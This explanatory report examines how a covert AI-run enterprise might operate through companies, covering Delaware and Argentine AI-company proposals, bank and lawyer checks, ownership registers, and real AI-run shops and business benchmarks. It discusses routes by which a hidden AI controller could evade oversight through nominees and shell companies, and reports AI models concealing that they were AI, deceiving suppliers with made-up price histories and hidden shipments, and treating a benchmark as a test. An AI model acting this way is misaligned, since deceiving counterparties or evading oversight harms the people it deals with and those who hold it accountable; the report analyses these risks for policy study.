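This is close to useless for a covert enterprise, because the company's name discloses that an AI runs it, and every trading partner must be told so again before doing business. The trial is also far too restrictive for an empire. An AIC may not be a bank, and each new use of AI needs its own application. Read literally, the draft also limits an AIC to dealing with other organisations, since its definition of a counterparty leaves out individuals. Under that reading, the Omegas could not have sold streaming subscriptions to individual customers.

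The draft is weaker on who owns the member. Quinn notes that many records are exempt from Delaware's freedom-of-information law, and the Delaware General Assembly draft does not expressly require an applicant to name the people who ultimately own it, although the committee may ask. A journalist who looked up an AIC might find only the name of another Delaware company. A beneficial owner could therefore stay out of public view, but the state could demand the business's logs at any time, and the committee of senior officials would have strong reasons to ask who owns the business.

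Quinn reports that nobody had introduced the draft in the General Assembly as of 19 November 2026. It has cleared a legislative subcommittee, according to Markovic's *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law* (2026). The next regular session opens in January 2027, and the measure would need three-fifths of the members of each house because it imposes a tax and fees. James Comer, who chairs the US House Oversight Committee, wrote to Governor Matt Meyer on 26 October to request documents about the plan, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). A committee chair cannot stop a state from passing a law, but the letter means that people outside Delaware are examining AICs before any exist.

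### Argentina's non-human corporation

On paper, Argentina's plan would require less human involvement. President Javier Milei outlined the idea of "non-human corporations" in the *Financial Times* in June 2026, and conceded that letting AIs use independent judgement in unpredictable settings "entails real risks". The Future of Life Institute's *Should AIs be people too* quotes that remark against him. By early July his government had sent a bill to Congress. *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that AI agents or robots would run the company, which could sign contracts and hold assets in its own right, and that human shareholders would be optional.

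This goes well beyond Delaware on ownership, where an AIC without a member dissolves. But even the most autonomous version, a company recorded on a blockchain and modelled on a DAO, still requires two human roles. Stanciuc, who relies on legal analyses of the draft, reports that a human legal representative must act for the company whenever a person's signature is needed. The company must also have a human promoter, who has unlimited liability for its obligations at formation.

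It would be hard to keep the promoter uninformed, because anyone who understood the risk would want to know what the company was about to do and who would pay if it failed. A promoter with too little money to worry about the risk would do little to reassure suppliers, and might lead a bank to ask questions. The legal representative could know much less, perhaps only that documents arrive for signature, and would then be in much the same position as a nominee director.

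A secret controller would probably find this form more useful than Delaware's, because a company with no shareholders has no owner on its register to trace. But Argentina belongs to FATF, whose standard on beneficial ownership covers people who control a company by means other than shares, so a bank there would still have grounds to ask who gives the AI its goals. The question is hypothetical for now, since the bill was before Congress in July and Markovic still described it as a proposal in December.

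### The case for bringing AI companies into the open

Supporters of these laws say autonomous commerce is coming whether or not legislatures approve. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez think a ban would fail because the technology already exists and the people behind it will keep testing the limits of the law. If the United States gives such businesses no legal way to operate, they expect the activity to move offshore and onto anonymous infrastructure that no court can reach. By contrast, an injured party can sue a recognised company, and the state can inspect it. They are promoting their own project, since Norm Ai leads the partnership developing the framework and the Secretary of State would chair the committee.

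Their argument is persuasive for firms that want to trade honestly and need customers to trust them. The proposal would do less to stop a group that wants to stay hidden, because it could ignore the new legal form and keep using ordinary companies with human directors. Registration might help indirectly, because if all honest AI businesses carried a label, a bank would have more reason to question an unlabelled company that had three employees but produced as much as three thousand would.

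*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a more general scheme for tracing AI agents. It addresses the problem that a routine task may involve hundreds of short-lived agents, some of which the user never knew existed, so a person who suffers harm cannot tell which agent to blame or who sent it. The paper's remedy is the "A-corp", a company that can represent any collection of AI agents, from one copy of one model to a coalition of several models. Victims would deal with a lasting company and could trace it to a responsible human. Its owners could lose their stake, and anyone who negligently or deliberately created a harmful system could not use the company as a defence. Because the design is meant to let strangers find the human owner, an A-corp would be no use for secrecy, as long as the trail led to the real owner and not to a stand-in.

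*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that governments already have an off-switch for any company that an AI runs, because they create companies and may dissolve them at their discretion. That holds for one company whose role the government knows about, but it is less reassuring when there are many. In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*, 2026), Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank notes that AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so their owners can split a business among many thinly funded ones. Capital rules that apply to each company separately then become ineffective. Delaware's committee could slow this down by examining each application, but a registry that accepted every form would not.

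### Hoel and Aguirre against machine corporations

The fullest attack on the idea is *The Rights Monster*, published on 2 December 2026 by Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist, and Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark founded and chairs. Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue that almost any legal rights for AI would lead by degrees to the loss of human control, and that companies run only by machines would be an early step. In *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"*, Hoel (2026) reasons that companies have acquired many of the rights of persons over several centuries, including the right to spend money on elections, and that an AI that runs a company can use all of them.

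Hoel and Aguirre call such a business a machine corporation, or M-corp. According to Markovic, their main objection is that nobody can be imprisoned for what it does. An M-corp faces at most a fine or dissolution, so it can break a rule whenever the expected profit exceeds the expected fine, while the managers of an ordinary firm also have to consider prison. Prosecutors would have trouble proving intent, because the evidence would be in reasoning logs that might run to billions of documents, some of them unreadable to people.

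They illustrate the danger with thousands of M-corps that register in the Marshall Islands and do business in America or Europe. When a regulator pursues one, the group challenges the regulator in court, moves whatever assets it can to sister companies and forms new companies to hold them. This counters the off-switch argument, because dissolving one company achieves little if its business has already moved to another. At least four American states have banned AI personhood, but the bans would not apply to M-corps, which are legally ordinary companies run by software.

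The scenario is a thought experiment, and parts of it would be hard to carry out. Thousands of companies need registered agents and, to use ordinary money, thousands of bank accounts. A group that fights regulators in several courts at once is no longer secret. The law also covers somewhat more than the scenario implies. Markovic notes that since January 2026 a California statute has prevented anyone who developed, modified or used an AI from escaping a claim by saying that the AI caused the harm on its own. Markovic adds that Hoel and Aguirre argue one side, and that the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue the opposite, that some rights for AI could make people safer.

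Hoel and Aguirre's remedies would hurt a covert enterprise more than either bill would. They want every company that forms or operates in a jurisdiction to have at least one identifiable person with real control over it and responsibility for what it does. A national registry would give each AI agent an identifier tied to a human supervisor, and the law would forbid AI reasoning that people cannot read. They also suggest that FATF could revise its standards to cut M-corps off from banks. If all this worked, a secret AI could not lawfully run a company unless at least one person knew about it.

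They admit they have not worked out how far one country could restrict companies formed in another, or how to stop people from taking money to act as the accountable human. The second gap is the nominee problem again, since a registry's records don't show whether the person listed controls anything. An official would have to question that person about the business to find out, and few governments could do that for every small company.

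A paid stand-in costs the enterprise less than a real manager, but has the same reasons as any nominee director to name the controller once there is a lawsuit or criminal inquiry. Hiring a different stand-in for each company increases the number of people who could do so. The enterprise could instead hire one person for forty companies, but the same name would then appear in forty files, and anyone who compared them could see that the companies are connected.

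## Lawyers, bankers and company-formation agents

A covert enterprise can choose its own directors, but its companies also depend on outsiders who have other clients and a licence or reputation to protect. An agent may file a company's papers, a bank holds its money, and a lawyer, accountant or auditor eventually reads its contracts or books. Governments require many of these outsiders to find out who is behind a client and to report signs of crime. Any of them might therefore learn the secret and, unlike most employees, be legally required to report it.

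### Checks and reports

Know-your-customer checks are the steps a gatekeeper takes to identify a client and the client's beneficial owner. The European Union has put its version into a single regulation, which applies from July 2027. According to Transparency International EU's *European Union's regulatory legislative framework on beneficial ownership* (2026), a gatekeeper must normally do the following before taking on a company:

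1. Identify the beneficial owners and take reasonable measures to verify who they are.
2. Understand the company's ownership and control structure.
3. Compare the answers with the government's register of owners.
4. Check the company and its owners against sanctions lists, and find out whether any owner holds a prominent public position.
5. For a riskier client, ask for more, such as where the money and the owner's wealth came from.

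In the EU, anyone who holds 25% or more of a company's shares, votes or other ownership interest is a beneficial owner. In Britain, the threshold is more than 25%. American banks must identify everyone who owns 25% or more of a company, plus one person who runs it.

A test based only on the percentage of shares held would miss someone who controls a company without owning any. The EU regulation therefore requires gatekeepers to apply a separate test for control, even after they find a large shareholder. This test covers anyone who can exercise significant influence over the company and impose relevant decisions on it. The Omegas would be beneficial owners under it, whoever held the shares in their film suppliers. But control is harder to check than shareholding, because an instruction sent by private message does not appear in the company's papers.

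If the gatekeeper cannot find an owner or doubts the one it has found, it must record that and identify the company's senior managers instead. It must not verify the managers' identities if doing so might alert the client to its doubts. A covert enterprise could have an account at a bank that has already recorded doubts about who owns it.

These checks identify people but do not require a client to disclose that software makes its decisions. *How to Count AIs* proposes tying every action by an AI to a human principal, and compares this to know-your-customer rules. No general duty of this kind exists yet, so a bank could complete its checks correctly and still know nothing about the AI.

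A gatekeeper who suspects a crime files a suspicious-activity report, a confidential notice to the national financial intelligence unit. In the United States that unit is FinCEN, a Treasury bureau, and a bank normally has 30 days to file after detecting the suspicious facts. In Britain an employee tells the firm's reporting officer, who decides whether to inform the National Crime Agency. A British professional covered by the rules can go to prison for up to five years for failing to report when there were reasonable grounds for suspicion, even if they suspected nothing. Warning the client is also an offence.

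The duty to report concerns crime, and secrecy alone is not a crime. If a company sells cartoons to real customers and pays its taxes, its money does not come from crime, however well it hides its owner. The American rule is somewhat broader and also covers transactions that have no apparent lawful purpose or do not fit the customer's business. A client who lies to a bank about its owner may also be committing fraud, which would give the bank something to report.

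A report also may not lead to an investigation. FinCEN received about 4.6 million reports in the 2023 fiscal year, far more than investigators could follow up individually.

### The company-formation agent

A formation agent files the papers that create a company and pays the government's fee. Many also rent out an office address or supply nominee directors and shareholders. In most countries the founders may file the papers themselves, but some jurisdictions, including Delaware and the British Virgin Islands, require every company to have a registered agent.

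The agent sees who ordered the company, who pays the annual fee and who answers official letters. An agent that forms a dozen companies for one client also sees that the companies are connected. But agents rarely see the business itself, and some deal only with other agents. Findley, Nielson and Sharman's *Global Shell Games* reports that the largest wholesalers look after tens of thousands of companies through networks of retailers, so a wholesaler may never deal with the person who wants the company.

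British formation agents must register with an anti-money-laundering supervisor, check their clients and report suspicions. A serious breach of the checking rules is punishable by up to two years in prison. Since March 2025, registered agents, accountants and solicitors have also been able to apply for authority to verify identities for the company register, according to Companies House. In the United States, anti-money-laundering law does not generally require formation agents to check clients or file reports.

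Agents who ignored what their clients were doing have sometimes faced little punishment. In December 2009 the Thai authorities searched a plane in Bangkok and found North Korean weapons bound for Iran. A New Zealand shell company set up by an agency called GT Group had leased the plane. Findley and colleagues recount in their book on shell companies that a New Zealand court convicted Lu Zhang, the company's nominee director, on 74 counts of giving a false address. The court soon released her because she clearly knew nothing about any other crime. The rest of GT Group's conduct was legal in New Zealand at the time.

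### The lawyer

A simple company can go for years without an outside lawyer. But forming one in Germany requires a notary, and a company can appear in American federal court only through a licensed attorney, so a single lawsuit there would require one. An enterprise that buys factories or licenses patents will need lawyers much sooner, because the other side will have its own and may want a signed legal opinion.

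A lawyer who designs the ownership structure sees more of the secret than any other gatekeeper, including which companies belong together and who gives the instructions. The lawyer may not know that an AI drafted those instructions. A lawyer who handles a single lease or dismissal sees only a small part of one company.

In Britain and the EU, lawyers must check clients and report suspicions, as other gatekeepers do, when they help to create or run companies or handle a client's money. Their duties are lighter when they give legal advice or represent a client in court. American lawyers have no general duty to file suspicious-activity reports. Since 2023 the American Bar Association's model rules, which states may adopt or alter, have included a duty to look into the facts of each engagement before accepting it and while it continues.

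Confidentiality rules make a client's secret safer with a lawyer than with a banker. A lawyer must not volunteer what a client has said in confidence, and a court usually cannot order the lawyer to disclose legal advice. In Britain, lawyers are also exempt from the duty to report information they receive in privileged circumstances.

This protection does not cover a client who uses the lawyer to commit a crime or fraud. English judges established the exception in *R v Cox and Railton* in 1884, and American courts apply a similar rule. The exception depends on the client's purpose, so the protection can fail even when the lawyer was innocent. An American judge may read disputed documents in private to decide whether it applies. The model rules also let a lawyer disclose information to prevent or repair serious financial harm from a fraud in which the client used the lawyer's services.

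A covert enterprise's legal protection therefore depends on whether it breaks the law. If it only wants privacy, its lawyers must keep the arrangement confidential, although American courts generally do not treat a client's identity as privileged. If it has lied to banks or tax offices with a lawyer's help, investigators can ask a court for the correspondence. A lawyer who knowingly took part risks prison and losing the right to practise, so has a strong reason to cooperate.

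### The banker

A trading company needs a bank more than any other gatekeeper, because staff, suppliers and tax offices expect to deal with an account in its name. The bank also sees every payment and must keep checking the company's activity against what the company said it would do, whereas a formation agent may hear from a client once a year.

Payments can reveal what ownership papers leave out. If six supposedly independent film studios all receive money from one customer and pay the same computing supplier, a bank that serves several of them can see the pattern, though a bank that serves only one sees much less. Rapid growth also attracts attention. A real bank would probably want to know how the Omegas' media company, a new studio with no visible production staff, had grown so fast.

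Banks can face very large penalties. In 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty in the United States to failures in its anti-money-laundering controls and agreed to pay about $3 billion. Employees who ignore signs of laundering are fired more often than they are jailed, but those who take bribes or knowingly help a launderer can go to prison.

Business incentives also influence how much suspicious activity banks report. Gao, Pacelli and Schneemeier (2022) studied how American banks responded when shale gas growth in unrelated states changed their incentives for reasons that had nothing to do with local crime. Banks that experienced more shale growth filed fewer suspicious-activity reports. The volume of reports also predicted later violations, and the results suggested that lax banks and criminal customers tend to find each other. An enterprise that brings a bank large deposits may therefore receive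 less scrutiny than its size warrants, at least until a regulator examines the bank.

### Accountants and auditors

An accountant keeps or checks a company's books and prepares its tax returns. The law rarely requires a company to hire an outside accountant, and AI can do much of the work. An outside accountant sees invoices, payroll and loans between companies, and can tell whether the staff and equipment on the books could plausibly have produced what the company sells. Outside accountants in Britain and the EU must check their clients and report suspicions. US accountants generally don't have to, although anyone paid to prepare a federal tax return must sign it.

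An auditor is an independent accountant who gives a formal opinion on a company's accounts. Small companies can usually avoid an audit. In Britain, a company that is not part of a group is generally exempt if it meets two of three limits: turnover of up to £15 million, assets of up to £7.5 million and up to 50 employees. Delaware does not require private companies to have an audit, but lenders and investors often insist on one.

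International accounting standards require a company to name its parent and its ultimate controlling party. Auditors must ask about related parties, meaning people and companies connected to the client, and look for undisclosed dealings with them. They normally attend the inventory count if the client holds a lot of stock. A British director or employee who knowingly or recklessly misleads the auditor on an important point can go to prison for up to two years.

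The person who leads an audit for a British firm must sign the report in their own name. Knowingly or recklessly signing a misleading report is a crime punishable by a fine, and a careless auditor may face a lawsuit or professional discipline. An auditor who resigns over a serious concern must explain it in a statement that normally goes to Companies House. The enterprise therefore cannot dismiss an auditor who asks questions as quietly as it could a bookkeeper.

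### Testing the formation agents

The best evidence on whether gatekeepers make these checks comes from researchers who posed as customers. In 2010 and 2011, Findley and colleagues sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 formation agents in 182 countries. They wrote as 21 invented consultants who wanted to form a company to limit their liability, reduce their taxes and keep their affairs confidential. Each email asked what identity documents the agent would need.

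The researchers assigned different versions of the email at random. The control version came from a consultant in a rich country with little corruption, such as Norway or New Zealand. In a second version, the consultant was from a country with a reputation for corruption and worked in government procurement. A third came from a citizen of a country associated with terrorism who worked for Muslim charities in Saudi Arabia. Other versions cited the international rules, mentioned penalties or offered extra money for confidentiality.

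A reply counted as compliant only if the agent asked for a certified copy of an official photo identity document. Of the agents who replied, 48% did not ask for proper identification, including 22% who asked for none. A customer outside the United States would have had to send about 12 emails on average, including those that went unanswered, to get an offer with no identity check.

American agents did especially badly. Most did not reply, but 41.5% of those who replied asked for no identity documents, compared with 16.5% in the international sample. Only 10 of the 1,722 agents in the American sample met the full standard. Agents in tax havens were stricter than those in rich countries, contrary to the usual assumption. *Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017) confirmed that difference in a peer-reviewed analysis covering 176 countries.

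Obvious warning signs had little effect. In the international sample, 8.7% of the control emails and 8.9% of the emails that suggested corruption produced an offer that required no identification. The figure fell to 5.4% for emails that suggested terrorism, and fewer agents answered them. Mentioning penalties did not make agents more likely to follow the rules, and offering extra money made them less likely to ask for certified documents.

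Agents who did not reply may have been discreetly refusing. To test this, the researchers sent American agents who had not replied a second inquiry, which asked little more than whether they were still in business. Most ignored that too, so few had stayed silent because the customer seemed suspicious.

A second round in 2020 and 2021, after a decade of new rules, found no visible improvement. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports that the share of approaches that led to an offer without identification rose from 8.7% to 10%, while the share that led to a demand for certified documents fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. Changes in the sample may explain part of the difference, because the researchers had searched for agents more thoroughly and some of the earlier ones had closed, including the firm at the centre of the Panama Papers. The paper also quotes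 David Lewis, then FATF's executive secretary, who said in 2019 that the preventive measures expected of banks had "a 100% failure rate".

Both rounds measured what agents said in emails. The researchers did not buy the companies, so some agents might still have asked for a passport before completing an order. Both rounds also predate Britain's compulsory identity verification. Besides shell companies, a covert enterprise needs bank accounts for its businesses.

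### Testing the banks

The same researchers then tested banks, this time with real companies. They set up 12 in places including the British Virgin Islands, Papua New Guinea, Pakistan, Delaware and New Zealand, and asked about 5,000 banks and 7,000 intermediaries for corporate accounts, according to *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, 2021). The companies claimed annual revenue of $500,000, $3 million or $30 million.

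In *Banking bad?*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) found that banks treated high-risk and low-risk companies almost alike, both in offering accounts and in trying to identify the owner. The amount of money on offer also made little difference. Banks did refuse more often, and fail to reply more often, when there were signs of terrorist financing. In about a third of the replies that asked for documents, the bank did not specify that they had to identify the beneficial owner, so any representative's papers might have been enough.

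The researchers suggest that banks follow fixed routines rather than weighing each customer's risk and profit. Such a bank may accept a covert enterprise's well-documented company without anyone wondering whether its story makes sense, but it may also reject an unusual company outright, however much business it offers. The test covered only the first exchange of emails, not the years of payments that a bank monitors afterwards.

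These studies suggest that gatekeepers are a weaker barrier than their legal duties imply, because many do not ask for the information that would give them something to report. But a large AI enterprise would deal with more gatekeepers than a shell company would, and for much longer.

### Ownership registers

A register of beneficial owners gives gatekeepers and investigators a record to compare with a client's answers. This comparison is useful because companies that conceal their owners are common in serious corruption. *Global Shell Games* (Sharman, 2014) cites an international study in which 150 of 213 large corruption cases involved shell companies or, more rarely, trusts.

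FATF last substantially revised Recommendation 24, its standard on companies, in 2022. Under the standard, countries should require companies to hold accurate and current information about their owners, and a public authority should hold it too unless another mechanism is equally efficient. Countries may set their own ownership threshold of up to 25%. FATF does not require them to make the information public.

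| Place | Who must report owners | Who can see the information |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Only foreign companies registered to do business there, and only for owners who are not US persons | Authorities, and some banks with the customer's consent |
| European Union | Companies formed in the EU, and foreign companies in certain situations | Authorities, gatekeepers and people with a legitimate interest |
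| United Kingdom | Most companies | Anyone, free of charge |

The United States has moved furthest from a general register. The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 would have made about 32 million companies tell FinCEN who owned them. An exemption in March 2025 cut that number to about 20,000 foreign companies, according to *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons* (Bisanz, Resnikoff and colleagues, 2026). On 11 August 2026 the Treasury made the exemption permanent and said it would delete the information US persons had already filed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says in *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (U.S. Department of the Treasury, 2026) that the change relieves law-abiding small businesses without compromising national security.

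American banks must still collect ownership information when a company opens an account, although FinCEN plans to revise that rule. For now, the bank is often the only outsider with a general duty to ask an American company who owns it, and there is no federal register of domestic owners it can use to check the answer.

The European Union made its registers public in 2018, but its Court of Justice struck down unrestricted access in 2022 because it interfered too much with privacy and data protection. Under the directive that followed in 2024, outsiders must show a legitimate interest in fighting money laundering or related crimes. The law presumes that journalists, campaign groups and academics who work on the subject have such an interest. Since 10 November 2026, registers have had 12 working days to answer a request and may extend that by another 12. They may not tell an owner which journalist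 has looked them up.

Many governments are late in applying the rules on access to registers. On 25 September 2026 the European Commission sent formal warnings over these rules to 18 member states, including Germany, France and Luxembourg (Abbott Pugh, 2026, *Two months on*). Estonia had narrowed access to its register in July.

Public ownership registers have exposed company owners without an insider's help. Transparency International EU's *Public Access to Beneficial Ownership Registers in the European Union* (2026) reports that in 2018 campaigners used Slovakia's register to identify the Czech prime minister as the sole beneficiary of a large agricultural company. In Luxembourg, more companies closed than opened in 2020, the year after its public register began. Some owners may have closed companies to avoid being named, though the timing alone does not prove it.

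Britain still lets anyone search its register of "people with significant control" for free. Because nobody checked the entries, it long contained obviously false ones, such as a Mr Jesus Christ who lived in "Heaven". New owners must now verify their identity within 14 days, and Companies House plans to mark the public record of those who miss the deadline. It has also found 14,000 inaccurate addresses for people with significant control. Trusts are less visible. The UK Government (2026) told a parliamentary committee that if a trustee counts as a person with significant control, the company must also report any beneficiary who has, or has the right to, significant influence or control over the trust's activities. Most British trusts record their beneficiaries in a separate register, which outsiders must apply to see.

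A register of company owners helps only if the named owner is the real one, which an identity check does not confirm. But an enterprise that names a stand-in creates a false record that a bank, auditor or reporter may later compare with other evidence.

### How many gatekeepers one company needs

An ordinary British company needs only one gatekeeper, a bank, while a Delaware company needs a bank and a registered agent. A large trading company will usually deal with all five kinds of gatekeeper. If two or three people at each firm handle its papers, that makes about 10 to 15 people, most of whom see only their own part.

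| Gatekeeper | Small company | Large company | What AI can do | What still needs a licensed person or firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formation or registered agent | None or one | One | Prepare and submit forms | Acting as registered agent where the law requires one |
| Lawyer | Usually none | One firm or more | Research and draft | Appearing in court, signing a legal opinion |
| Bank | One | One or more | Answer questions, assemble documents | Opening and keeping the account |
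| Accountant | None | One, or staff of its own | Keep the books, prepare returns | Signing as a paid tax preparer in the United States |
| Auditor | None | One firm | Prepare schedules and explanations | Signing the audit report |

None of these people has to know what the company is hiding for it to operate, provided they believe what the client tells them. About half the professional intermediaries in the FATF and Egmont Group cases were complicit, but many of those schemes involved money that was criminal from the start. For a company with a lawful product, a reasonable estimate is that between zero and two of these professionals would know. The most likely to know is the lawyer or formation agent who designs the ownership structure, followed by an accountant who sees the accounts of several companies.

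AI could make the most difference to that design work. A core group with a capable AI could plan the structure itself and give each professional only a narrow task, so it might not need a witting lawyer. People who know very little can provide the remaining signatures. But professionals are personally responsible for what they sign, and a careful one who receives finished documents from a client they have never met will want to know who wrote them.

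Gatekeepers can use AI too. If a bank lets software approve routine accounts, fewer people will see the enterprise's file and be able to talk about it. But the same software could compare payments across all customers and detect that forty seemingly unrelated companies behave like one, which an employee who sees only one file could not do.

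## Staff that an AI-run business still hires

A covert enterprise's own staff see it every working day, while lawyers and bankers see it when it needs their services. How many staff it needs depends on how much of the work AI can do. Since 2025, several groups have tested this by putting AI in charge of real or simulated businesses. In the real shops, AI took over most of the manager's job and hired people for the physical work.

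### Andon Market

Andon Market is a boutique in San Francisco's Cow Hollow neighbourhood that sells books, candles, prints and games. Its owner, Andon Labs, is a startup that tests how AI behaves when it runs a business. According to Stan's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026), the startup signed a three-year lease, gave an AI agent named Luna $100,000, a corporate card and internet access, and told it to open a shop and make a profit. Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, and commissioned a mural. It watches the shop through security cameras and deals with suppliers by email and phone. Luna ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 in August and on the newer Claude Fable 5.2 by December. A photograph in KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* shows Fable 5.2 on the shop's screen.

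Luna, the AI that runs a San Francisco store, advertised for staff because it had concluded that it needed people, according to an Andon Labs post quoted by Blooloop. It interviewed applicants on Google Meet for five to 15 minutes each, did most of the talking and offered jobs to about half of them, RetailWire reports. It did not tell applicants that it was an AI unless they asked, because it thought this would confuse them and put off good candidates. By August it had hired three people, according to Pirate Wires (2026). A reporter for Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) saw the attendants greet customers and restock the shelves.

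The business involves other people besides its clerks. Andon Labs formally employs all the clerks, with guaranteed pay. Fortune (2026) reports that co-founder Lukas Petersson describes the business as having no human "decision-makers", which is a narrower claim than having no humans. In Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, the AI agent Luna writes that it makes dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and asks what it calls the Board for help with broken tools or uncertain strategy. A covert enterprise that used an AI of this quality would need people to do what the Board does, and they would know that an AI was running the business.

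The shop has made sales but no profit. In April Luna predicted that the shop would be profitable within three months, but the founders thought this unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. By September, $60,000 of the original $100,000 remained, and revenue was far below the cost of running the AI, according to an SFGate article excerpted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). The December photograph shows an unlabelled $26,247.21 on Luna's screen. If that is the shop's balance, it had fallen further by then. Petersson blamed the losses on lenient management and a lack of business intuition, according to Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers*.

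The leniency became public in August, when Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. It gave warnings and arranged extra training but took no further action until Andon Labs told it to search its memory for its rules and reconsider whether the worker was a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, and humans at the company reviewed and carried out the recommendation. Petersson thought a human manager would have acted much sooner.

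Andon Labs also has an AI-run café in Stockholm, where an agent named Mona does the ordering. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, reports that in its first week Mona bought 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. When the staff pointed this out, it suggested using the high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. It also bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. Such mistakes do little harm when a barista notices them, but catching them means that the baristas do some of the managing.

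### Anthropic's office shops

Anthropic and Andon Labs had tried a smaller business in 2025. In the first phase of *Project Vend*, a Claude model ran a self-service shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month while Andon Labs employees restocked it. Schäfer, in *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco*, recalls the trial as bad business followed by an identity crisis. The model sold metal cubes at a loss, gave discounts to almost anyone who asked and told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. At one point it insisted that it was a person who would deliver orders in a blue blazer.

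A second phase, with newer models and another agent acting as chief executive, went better, but Anthropic concluded that the agents still needed substantial human support. In December 2025, *Wall Street Journal* reporters acting as customers talked a similar machine in their office into giving away its whole stock, and it then went bankrupt.

### Simulated and online businesses

A simulation removes the physical work, so it tests management alone. In Vending-Bench 2, another Andon Labs test, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year, during which suppliers may cheat it or go out of business. GPT-6 Astra led the table in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* with an average final balance of $15,515. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (24 September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol made $14,428, Grok 4.7 made $10,537 and Claude Opus 5.5 made $9,235.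 Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon Labs' estimate that a good human strategy could earn about $63,000, roughly four times the best model's result.

The scores may partly reflect how the models interpret the test. In November Claude Fable 5.2 came only 12th, according to the Chinese outlet 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). It recognised the test, recalled details from the original paper and treated complaints and supplier failures as likely traps. It also ordered quantities too small to get wholesale prices. A model that treated the business as real might have taken larger risks.

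The three models tested in September also deceived their suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 followed a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. In a real business, a cheated supplier could complain to the bank or sue, and someone might then have to testify for the company.

In *AutoVend*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a larger simulation in which five models each managed 20 vending machines and a shared warehouse for 180 simulated days, starting with 40,000 yuan. For comparison, a simple program that restocks by formula finished with about 211,000 yuan. GPT-6.1 Sol beat it with an average of 309,000. The other four models averaged between 92,000 and 148,000, although every run ended with more money than it started with.

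Some of the errors resembled those at Andon Market. One model tried to distribute more units of a product than the warehouse held, corrected itself, and tried the same thing again five days later. The simulator charges 35 yuan for each restocking visit to a machine and assumes that somebody makes the visit. An AI running twenty machines would therefore still need people to drive between them.

The newest test, Make Me a Million-Bench, used real money and left out the physical work. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each founded five online businesses, with $1,000 for each business and no human help. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all 15 had lost money after 77 hours. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with an average loss of $89 and no sales. It spent little on advertising and refused to accept websites' terms of service. Andon Labs' *Make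 Me a Million-Bench* lists a service that printed funeral programmes, which made two sales and lost $503.

Three days is too short to judge a business, and the rules banned unsolicited sales messages. Few human founders would have made a profit either. But Tegmark's Prometheus doubles its money three times a day, so it would have multiplied its capital more than 500-fold in the same 77 hours. The AI on public sale in December 2026 is nowhere near that. The scenario requires a secret AI that is much better at business, and it would need less help from people than Luna does.

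### How few people real companies employ

Established companies give a better idea of how many people remain when AI does much of the work. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The figure counts changes, not hours, so a change counts the same whether an engineer typed one instruction or rewrote half the program. But it suggests that one of the companies best placed to automate its own work still has a person involved in most of it.

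The table compares industries by the number of employees for each $100 million of yearly revenue. Most figures come from company annual reports. Klarna's come from the prospectus for its share sale, Midjourney's and Jane Street's from press reports, and Lovable's from an announcement in July 2025, when its revenue was running at $100 million a year.

| Company | Period | Revenue | Employees | Employees per $100 million | Source |
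|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jane Street (securities trading) | 2024 | $20.5 billion | 3,000 | 15 | Press reports |
| Midjourney (AI images) | 2023 | $200 million | 40 | 20 | Press reports |
| Netflix (streaming) | 2024 | $39.0 billion | 14,000 | 36 | Annual report |
| Lovable (AI tool for building software) | July 2025 | $100 million a year | 45 | 45 | Announcement |
| Klarna (online payments) | 2024 | $2.8 billion | 3,400 | 121 | Prospectus |
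| Costco (warehouse shops) | Year to September 2024 | $254 billion | 333,000 | 131 | Annual report |
| Walmart (supermarkets) | Year to January 2025 | $681 billion | 2.1 million | 308 | Annual report |
| Starbucks (cafés) | Year to September 2024 | $36.2 billion | 361,000 | 997 | Annual report |
| Digital Realty (data centres) | 2024 | $5.55 billion | 3,900 | 70 | Annual report |
| TSMC (computer chips) | 2024 | $90 billion | 84,000 | 93 | Annual report |
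| Eli Lilly (drugs) | 2024 | $45.0 billion | 47,000 | 104 | Annual report |
| Tesla (cars and batteries) | 2024 | $97.7 billion | 126,000 | 129 | Annual report |
| First Solar (solar panels) | 2024 | $4.2 billion | 8,100 | 193 | Annual report |

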